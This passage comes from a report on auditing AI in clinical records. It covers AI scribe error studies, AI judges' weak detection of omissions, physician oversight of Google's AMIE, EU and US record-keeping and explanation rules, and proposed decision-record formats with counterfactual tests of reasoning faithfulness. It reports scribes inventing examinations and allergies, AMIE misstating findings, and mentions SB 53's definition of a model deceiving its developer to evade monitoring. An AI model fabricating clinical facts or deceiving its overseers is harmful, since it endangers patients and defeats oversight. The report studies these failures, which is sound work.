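Jiang and colleagues report intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for IDEA, the marking scheme for medical students' notes, of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. At 0.53, almost half the variation in scores does not come from differences between the notes. Revised-IDEA reached 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). Its more specific criteria probably explain part of the improvement, but the figures come from different studies, and an ICC also rises when the notes in the sample differ more in quality.

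Raters can also agree on a total while disagreeing about what makes it up. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool*, two reviewers tested a checklist on 27 children's records. The ICC for the number of triggers per record was 0.794, but only 60.4% of the triggers they reported were the same. Similarly, a high ICC for Revised-IDEA shows that raters agree on how well a note sets out its reasoning, but they could still both be wrong about whether the reasoning is good.

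### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers usually know the outcome, which the doctor did not, and this can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave physicians a case history and four possible diagnoses and asked how likely each had been. Some physicians were first told which diagnosis was supposedly correct. When that diagnosis was one of the least likely, they gave it a much higher probability than physicians who had been told nothing.

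The patient's outcome also affects whether reviewers judge the care appropriate. Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

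Peer review and trigger tools are both prone to this bias because the reviewer knows that something went wrong. A hospital could show reviewers the record only up to discharge and mix in cases that turned out well. This is easy to do with an electronic chart or an AI system's log, and it would bring the review closer to judging what a competent doctor could have known at the time, as a court does.

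### One AI-drafted note in three

AI scribes make one part of the reviewer's job easier, because there can be a full transcript to compare with the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Clinicians and actors recorded 57 of them in the style of British primary care, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, and the three scribes together produced 565 notes.

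An AI model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, but several searches often found the same error, so these may represent about 265 distinct errors. The panel upheld at least one error in 31.3% of the notes (177 notes; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

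Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for a total of ten telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which might lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed an ECG as done before anyone had arranged it.

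One scribe's most common failure was omitting a diagnosis that the clinician had stated, which happened in 22 consultations. In one, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the resulting advice. A reader would therefore find a plan with no assessment to support it.

The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Without those errors, the share of notes affected falls to 24.8%. The study also had no doctor-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show that scribes do worse than doctors. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, emergency doctors also recorded examinations that observers did not see.

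People checked only a small part of the results. A physician among the authors judged 21 of the 618 findings without knowing which items the panel had upheld, and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a different sample. But the two also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rejected, and called every one an error. Either the panel was very strict, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags, and there is no way to know which from these checks. The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits when buyers worry about the quality of AI output. They did not use its commercial products in the study, and they released their prompts and findings for others to check.

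### One instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues had the harsher of their two models review 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 possible errors, again under a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible ground for doing so. The new one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

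| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The harsher model upheld 121 candidates under the strict instruction and 1,023 under the lenient one, including all 121 from the strict round. Treating the two rounds as two reviewers gives a kappa of about 0.05, which means agreement was barely above the level expected by chance.

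The experiment involved only AI reviewers, but it suggests one reason human reviewers disagree. Two doctors may notice the same gap in a note and differ over whether it is serious enough to count. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

The right instruction depends on the purpose of the review. A hospital that wants to fix drafts before doctors sign them needs something like the lenient standard, while a hospital deciding whether to discipline someone needs a stricter one. A vendor's error rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which instruction the reviewers followed. Under the strict standard, reviewers are also more likely to uphold errors they can settle by looking. The panel upheld 32.2% of suspected errors involving a wrong dose or measurement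 and 24.6% of those involving invented content, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

### Finding what is missing

If a note falsely records an examination, the reviewer can check by searching the transcript for one. But to catch an omission, the reviewer first has to think of the missing fact.

In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI judges detect omissions compared with additions and alterations. These judges are models that read a transcript and a note and look for errors. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, they had removed a fact from one note, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and in 202 they had added or altered one. They then tested eight versions of a judge, varying what it checked, how it answered and how often they asked. With ties counted as half, the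 judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%.

In practice, a judge sees a single note with no error-free version to compare it to, which makes the task even harder. The version that flagged the most notes with omissions caught 42% of them, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt or asking several times helped little. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 57% to 67%, but it also got better at finding false statements, so the gap between the two remained.

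Changing the task worked better. The researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript before it saw the note, then check whether the note contained each one. The model could then answer specific questions, such as whether the note mentioned the antibiotic allergy, instead of asking whether anything was missing. When the system flagged every note that lacked a critical fact, it caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 23 complete notes. A single long prompt using the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

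Those rates did not hold for notes from the commercial scribes, where the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes that the panel had cleared. Some of those flags may have been right, because the panel was so strict. When the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the first method caught none of the 57 cases and the second caught four.

A test on student work shows a similar weakness. Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026, *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, mark 79 records by Spanish medical students against a checklist of about 48 items. It agreed with the professors on 94.2% of the items they had marked as correct but only 59.5% of those they had marked as missing or wrong. When three professors re-examined the disagreements, they sided with the model in 63.8% of cases, so the human graders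 had made many of the mistakes. The three professors could consult the model's reasoning before their final decision, which may have swayed them.

It is less clear that people find omissions harder to catch than false statements. *For the record: a narrative review of ambient voice technology* suggests that they may, for the same reason as the machines. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, a quarter to a third of the time. They didn't have the source documents, and a message is shorter than a chart. On that evidence, omissions aren't especially hard for people to catch, as they are for the machines, but people miss most errors of either kind.

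Missing reasoning is harder to find than a missing fact. If a note omits an allergy that the patient mentioned, a reviewer can find it in the transcript, but the transcript will not contain a diagnosis that nobody thought of. The note on the man with chest pain never mentions a tear in the aorta, and neither would a list of facts from his consultation. To notice the gap, a reviewer needs a list from outside the case, such as the dangerous causes of chest pain, and has to check the note for each one.

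### How carefully do doctors check before they sign?

Doctors who sign a note are supposed to catch these errors before anyone relies on it. Brady reports that clinicians answer for mistakes in the drafts they sign. British regulators don't treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review, and that decision depends on the clinician actually reviewing the summary.

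Human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review of ambient voice technology. But these errors are mostly wrong words, which a reader can see on the page. In the best-known study of such notes, by Zhou and colleagues (2018), professional transcriptionists also corrected the text before the physician signed it. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI scribe's draft, which would use up much of the time a scribe is meant to save.

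The evidence from AI scribes in real clinics is thin. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes. That is probably an undercount, because a physician who misses an omission when signing a note is likely to miss it in a survey too. In a scribe vendor's own study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged trivial ones.

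None of this work measures how often a doctor signs a draft that contains a serious error. Fox and colleagues did not measure this either, but they call it the obvious next study.

### A physician between the AI and the patient

Google has tested a system whose main safeguard is a physician's approval. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE, a medical chatbot, to take a patient's history by text. It was not supposed to give individual advice, and a second AI agent checked each reply before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a SOAP note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician read both beside the transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

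Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The 20 supervising physicians did not know who had written the notes. Other physicians rated the results.

AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on each case's checklist, compared with 40% for the physicians and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The supervisors approved its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Supervision took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for full consultations by text in an earlier study.

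The supervision was less impressive. The supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Raters judged that the supervisors had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 cases, but the supervisors withheld approval in only four, so they must have approved the message in at least seven of those cases. Some of those messages may still have been safe, for instance if they recommended the right tests.

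The supervisors did better at catching false statements than at judging diagnoses. AMIE misreported something in about one note in eight, roughly as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the supposed absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. In a qualitative review, Vedadi and colleagues found that the supervisors consistently corrected such misstatements. The supervisors had the transcript next to the note, so they could check a stated fact in seconds. Judging a diagnosis took more thought, and AMIE's drafts were often right already, so a change could more easily make them worse.

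The patients in the study were actors, the consultations were in text, and the human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the study is a poor guide to how AMIE compares with clinicians in practice. The supervisors had no training in it either, and they could not question the patient themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employs most of the authors. The researchers didn't plant reasoning errors in the notes, so the study doesn't show what share of such errors a supervisor would catch.

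The supervisors often shortened AMIE's long notes by deleting its justification for the differential diagnosis. A reviewer who read only the edited note would see the diagnosis and the plan but not the argument that connected them.

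## What do current rules require AI systems to record?

If a hospital used a system like AMIE for real patients, hardly any rule written for AI would require it to keep the justifications that the supervisors deleted. Most rules require an automatic log of events or a general account of how a system works and how well it performs. A few give people a right to the reasons for a decision about them, usually on request and after the decision has been made.

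### The EU's AI Act

The broadest of these laws is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its record-keeping duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which it identifies through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, the pricing of health insurance and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. AI in a product covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Software that decided how urgently the man with chest pain should see a doctor would come under Annex III. Software that interpreted his results and recommended discharge would probably be a medical device under Annex I.

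*Article 12* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider (the developer) and the deployer (here the hospital) monitor the system. The article does not mention reasons or list the events to be logged, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

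The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor would want the same information in the case of the man with chest pain, above all what data the software received and who checked its advice. The Act does not specifically require logs for medical software to include these details.

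RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws can require a longer one. German medical staff must keep a patient's chart for ten years, but a hospital that kept its AI logs only for the minimum period could delete them long before it received a malpractice claim. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may also control few of the logs.

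Two documents describe the system as a whole. Recital 71, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes technical documentation for regulators that covers the system's capabilities, limitations, data, training and testing. Deployers receive instructions for use, which under the European Commission's *Article 13* must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output. A provider must therefore describe any explanation feature the system has, but this item doesn't clearly require the provider to build one. The article also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a regulator could one day interpret that broad standard as requiring systems to give reasons for their output.

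The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires overseers to record whether they followed the system's advice, or why.

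The European Commission's *Article 86* is the only article that gives patients a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of an Annex III system. An affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a person makes with the software's help, but it doesn't apply to medical devices that fall outside Annex III.

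It also doesn't require anyone to write the reasons down at the time. A hospital could write the explanation after learning how the case ended, when hindsight would distort it. The European consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A patient would find that difficult if they asked for an explanation after seven months and the hospital had deleted the log after six.

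### When these duties apply

As of December 2026, no hospital has to keep a log under the AI Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the EU's official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the high-risk rules still cover medical devices, although they no longer cover machinery.

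One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which could specify what a log should contain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the amendments cosmetic for record-keeping, because they left the articles on logging, instructions, oversight and explanations unchanged.

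Two other changes could still weaken those articles in hospitals. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit some of the Act's duties there, including those on logging, instructions and oversight, as long as overall protection does not fall.

The amendments also clarify a grace period for existing products. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A chest pain tool that first went on sale in July 2028 could remain on the market for years without the required log. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

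The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right depends on Chapter III's definition of a high-risk system, which doesn't yet apply, and the grace period seems to exclude systems already on the market. The right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

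### What the EU court requires under data protection law

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Those words could mean a general description of the software or the reasons for one person's result.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By the same logic, a hospital could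 not meet the duty by providing a long, raw chain of thought.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For the man with chest pain, the explanation might be that the software would have recommended admission if his second troponin had been raised. A hospital could find this out without a reasoning trace by rerunning the model with that result changed, which is one of the faithfulness tests described earlier. A plausible trace would not satisfy the phrase "actually applied" if it misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

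If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An AI provider that encrypts its model's reasoning might have to submit that reasoning too if it were necessary for the explanation.

This right's main limit is that it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. It doesn't cover a decision that a doctor makes independently after considering the software's advice. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), however, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If a hospital's doctors accept nearly every recommendation within seconds, the software's output might therefore count as the decision.

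### The FDA and independent review

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. HIPAA requires hospitals to log events, but the most important text on the reasons behind a recommendation is about which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device.

A 2016 law, summarized in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), removed some software from the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG waveform. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.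 The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the statutory framework is the same.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant information about the individual patient, along with what is known and unknown. For the man with chest pain, the screen might show both troponin results with their times and a note that nobody had entered his family history.

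This would help his doctor judge whether sending him home was sensible, but it might not show why the software had recommended it. A model could reach its answer by a shortcut and then display good evidence for it, which the doctor could still review independently. That review may matter most for the patient's safety that day, but an auditor investigating why the software failed would learn less from the evidence.

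The criterion also concerns what the software shows, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a record of what was displayed. The guidance isn't binding. A developer whose software fails the criterion faces regulation as a device maker, which brings duties such as reporting serious injuries but no general duty to record the reasons for each recommendation.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation rather than several alternatives. But when the agency judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room may not have time for a review that would be easy in a clinic.

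### Certification rules and state laws

The federal certification rules for EHR software require the most detailed general description of a predictive tool. Since January 2025, certified products that include such a tool have had to give users access to 31 facts about it, such as its intended use, its training data, and the results of tests for validity and fairness. ONC's December 2025 proposal would also have dropped this requirement, which ONC called a "model card", but the office later scaled the proposal back. All 31 facts describe the tool in general, so keeping or dropping the requirement doesn't change what an auditor can learn about one patient's score.

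The same certification rules come closer to charting in what they require for alerts that follow fixed clinical rules. The software must let users give feedback on these alerts, and must be able to export that feedback with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. This is roughly what an auditor would want to know about an override, but the requirement does not cover predictive tools.

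State insurance laws come closer to requiring reasons. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must decide, taking account of the patient's history and circumstances, and state regulators can inspect the software. The statute it amended already required insurers to explain a denial in writing, including the criteria they used and the clinical reasons. The insurer must also give the patient's doctor the name of the professional responsible. These disclosure rules apply whether or not the insurer used AI, but they don't require a record of what the software advised.

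Laws on AI in clinical care mostly require disclosure or review. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records the AI creates, following the state medical board's standards. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read them first.

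Colorado's SB 24-205, as first passed in 2024, would have gone further. After an adverse decision about, for example, insurance or health care, the organization using the AI system would have had to state the main reasons and how much the system had contributed. But the law exempted many recommendations that a health professional has to carry out, which would include most advice to doctors. The legislature postponed the law before it could take effect, so the original text is more useful as an example of what a state might require than as a statement of current law.

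### Frontier safety laws

Another group of laws applies to the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similar framework and incident reports within 72 hours.

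These laws address disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Bad advice about one man's chest pain falls far below that threshold. Neither law requires developers to record the reasons for individual outputs.

SB 53 touches on reasoning traces indirectly. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might well discover such deception by reading the chain of thought. But the law doesn't require the developer to keep the chain of thought, make it legible or test whether it is faithful. The monitorability disclosures that Davies and Bearman compared are still voluntary.

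### What doctors must record and AI systems need not

The table compares what charting rules require of doctors with the nearest duty in the AI rules.

| In a doctor's record | Nearest duty for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Clinical findings | A log of events, which must include inputs only for remote biometric identification |
| A differential diagnosis where one is indicated (Ontario) | None |
| An evident rationale for treatment (Ontario) | An explanation on request, under Article 86 or the GDPR |
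| An entry made at the time | An automatic log, for events only |
| A signature | The identity of those who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification |
| Corrections that preserve the original | None |

Medical and AI rules differ less on recording reasons than they seem to, because most medical regulators don't explicitly require doctors to write down their reasons either. In the EU, a patient may eventually have a clearer right to an explanation of a decision made with AI than to a written rationale in the chart. But doctors have to write their records promptly, while nobody has to produce the explanation until someone asks for it.

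The AI Act requires a hospital to choose competent overseers, but for medical software it doesn't require a record of which of them, if any, looked at a particular case. This omission matters less as long as a doctor makes the final decision, since the doctor still has to sign the note. It will matter more if software begins to act on its own recommendations.

None of these rules requires a record of any part of the differential, whether that is the other conditions an AI system considered, the evidence against them, or the dangerous ones it never considered. The software could recommend sending the man home with a diagnosis of reflux, and its developer and the hospital could meet every duty described here without recording whether the software had considered a heart attack.

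Another part of the AI Act does require providers to record why they rejected an alternative. A provider that uses sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to correct bias in a high-risk system must record why this was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

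## What would a charting-style record of an AI decision contain?

A decision record is a structured entry, separate from the chain of thought, that lists an AI system's inputs, options, reasons and action for later review. Current rules don't require such a record, but researchers have begun to design one. Three designs from 2026 focus on different parts of the record: the action, the argument, and the facts about the patient.

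### Three published designs

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an AI agent and a hospital's systems. When the agent proposes a step in arranging a patient's care, the software applies fixed rules to approve it, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person. It records the whole exchange. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility considers two options. One is close to the family, but nobody has verified that it can provide the necessary care. The other can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the patient's insurance network. The software returns the plan because a required screening form is missing.

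To test the checks, the Duke University team took 300 proposals, 200 for simulated patients and 100 based on anonymized hospital records. They planted five kinds of fault in each, such as an invented policy number or outdated chart data. The software caught 91.1% of the faults in the simulated set and 87.4% in the hospital-based set. All but two of the misses involved missing documents, which were hard to score because every original proposal already lacked the same form. The team had derived the faults from the software's own rules, so the results show that the checks work as designed but not that they would catch the mistakes agents make in practice. None of the faults was a bad clinical argument, and the study involved no patients. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent application for the system.

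*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record of the argument. It contains a claim, the type of claim, the evidence, the objections, any missing evidence, and a verdict of accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. It also has a field for the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. For the man with chest pain, "two normal troponins, so a heart attack is unlikely" assumes that enough time had passed for troponin to rise. The record would show whether the model stated that assumption or someone else had to supply it.

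In the paper's main illustration, a model gives a rescue boat a 92% chance of getting through a flooded channel, but the conditions are unlike those the model was built for, so the verdict is to defer until a drone has inspected the channel. The drone finds debris, and a new version of the record rejects the route but keeps the old forecast. The figures are invented, and the paper is a specification that reports no experiment. Chang and Chang concede that their automatic checks only compare fields with one another, so a model that fabricated its evidence could pass them all.

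Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, focus on the facts that go into the argument. A language model normally works from whatever parts of the chart the software retrieves and keeps no picture of the patient after it answers. They want hospitals to maintain a lasting, versioned record of the system's assessment of each patient, separate from the evidence for it. In their example, a patient needs a scan with contrast dye, which can be risky for people with weak kidneys. The last kidney test in the chart dates from January 2022, and results from another institution in 2023 never arrived. In 2024, a model that relies on the retrieved text may report that the last result was fine and recommend going ahead. The proposed system would report that current kidney function is unknown and that a quick blood test would settle it. Pissarra and Souza constructed this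 comparison without running it, and both work for a company that is building such a system.

| Field | ClinGuard | TRACE | Governed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snapshot with links to the chart | Evidence and the credibility of its source | Evidence with its source and four times |
| Options | Options considered, with codes for why the system rejected them | Objections and rival explanations | Simulated plans, kept apart from the facts |
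| Reasons | Rules applied and their results | Evidence, assumptions and type of claim | Whether each statement is observed, inferred or predicted |
| Unknowns | Missing documents and conflicts | Missing evidence and how to get it | Several kinds of absence |
| Responsibility | Required sign-offs | Later decisions based on the record | Rules on who may assert or correct a fact |
| Corrections | New linked entry | New linked version | New evidence linked to the old |
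| Tested so far | Planted faults, speed and load | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the three needs the raw chain of thought, which suits hospitals that can't obtain it. Hospitals could also build on existing formats. A survey in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) includes a logging format for clinical AI that extends FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records.

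### A record for the man with chest pain

Suppose an AI triage assistant advises sending the man home. The record below combines elements of all three designs. Its clinical details are illustrative and don't come from a guideline.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 12 May, 18:05, from the treating doctor's account: admit or send home? | Software |
| 2. Versions | Exact model version, its instructions and settings, and the hospital's chest pain protocol | Software |
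| 3. Inputs | Troponin drawn 17:10, reported 17:58, received 18:01: below limit. Troponin drawn 14:10: below limit. ECGs 14:05 and 17:05: reported normal. Blood pressure 158/94, right arm, from the nurse. History, typed by the doctor at 14:30. | Software |
| 4. Missing inputs | Earlier ECGs: at another hospital, unavailable. Left-arm blood pressure: not measured. Leg swelling: not documented. | Software, from a checklist |
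| 5. Options | Send home; observe overnight; scan the chest | Model |
| 6. Diagnoses considered | Reflux, heart attack, angina, clot in the lungs, tear in the aorta | Model |
| 7. For sending home | Pain follows meals. Two normal troponins, the second seven hours after onset. Assumes that seven hours is long enough. | Model |
| 8. Against | Age 55, smoker. Angina not excluded. No test for a tear in the aorta. | Model |
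| 9. Advice | Home. Family doctor within a week. | Model |
| 10. Reconsider if | The laboratory revises a troponin result. Pain comes on with effort, spreads, or brings breathlessness. | Model |
| 11. Decision | Agreed, 18:30. Doctor's name, registration number and reason. | Doctor; software adds the time |

Software can fill in lines 1 to 4 by copying them from other systems, so nobody has to trust the model for them. The several times in line 3 come from Pissarra and Souza, who want a record of when something happened, when somebody documented it, when the system received it, and when the system first took it into account. If the second troponin result had arrived at 18:10, the advice could not have relied on it, even though the man's blood was drawn an hour earlier.

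Line 4 also follows their proposal, which distinguishes a negative finding from information that nobody measured, nobody documented or the system couldn't obtain. For example, "No allergies documented" may mean only that nobody asked. This line is limited because software can report an item as missing only if it is on the checklist.

Lines 5 to 10 depend on the model, but software can check parts of them. It can confirm that the facts in lines 7 and 8 appear in line 3, calculate the seven hours, and compare line 6 with the hospital's list of dangerous causes of chest pain. Those checks would catch an invented test result or an omitted diagnosis. They can't show that the model gave a listed diagnosis any weight, or that the reasons in line 7 produced the advice. For line 10, software can check for a revised troponin result and alert the doctor, but only the man can notice whether he has pain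 on the stairs.

Line 11 should record more than a name. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) would require a named reviewer and a written reason for each change a person makes to an AI system's output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives human overrides their own section. The EHR's audit log could supply a list of the results in line 3 that the doctor had opened before agreeing.

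ClinGuard reveals tampering by giving each entry a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anybody alters them. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so altering an entry breaks the chain. Somebody with enough access could still replace the whole chain, so Wu and colleagues want hospitals to send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals.

### Testing the model's reasons by running it again

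The reason in line 7 implies that a raised second troponin would have changed the advice. A hospital can test this implication on the model but not on the doctor.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a test for software that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When the software rejects a patient, one model edits the chart to remove only the stated reasons for the rejection. Another model checks that the edit removed those reasons, left other relevant facts unchanged and produced a clinically coherent chart. The original software then runs again on the edited chart. Neither of the other two models is given the software's first verdict, which reduces the risk that they steer the result.

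For the troponin result, a hospital could do the following:

1. Run the model 20 times on the recorded inputs, to see how often it repeats its advice.
2. Change the second troponin to "raised" wherever it appears, including in typed notes, and have a clinician or another model check that the case still makes sense.
3. Run the model 20 times on the changed case.
4. Reword the history without changing its meaning, and run the model 20 more times.

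Suppose the model advises discharge in 19 of the 20 original runs, 18 of the reworded ones and 2 of those with a raised troponin. Raising the troponin lowers the rate of discharge advice by 85 percentage points, while rewording lowers it by only 5, so the advice clearly depends on the troponin result. If the model instead advised discharge in 17 of the runs with a raised troponin, the hospital should stop trusting line 7 and probably the model as well.

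Jiang and colleagues warn that a changed answer in this test doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. Almost any competent model would change its answer if the troponin were raised, even one that had sent this man home because the department was full. The hospital therefore also has to change facts that the model did *not* cite.

An example in *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows what that can reveal. Two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a man with an irregular heartbeat, and both correctly answer 2. One takes his high blood pressure from the clinical note, as it should, while the other infers it from a kidney test. If the kidney result were normal, the correct score would still be 2, but the second model's answer would change.

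The choice of edits matters too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that changing one fact at a time misses how facts interact, and that an edit very far from the original case tests something else. Changing the man's age from 55 to 5, for example, would mostly test what the model knows about children.

The other fields that the model wrote need different tests:

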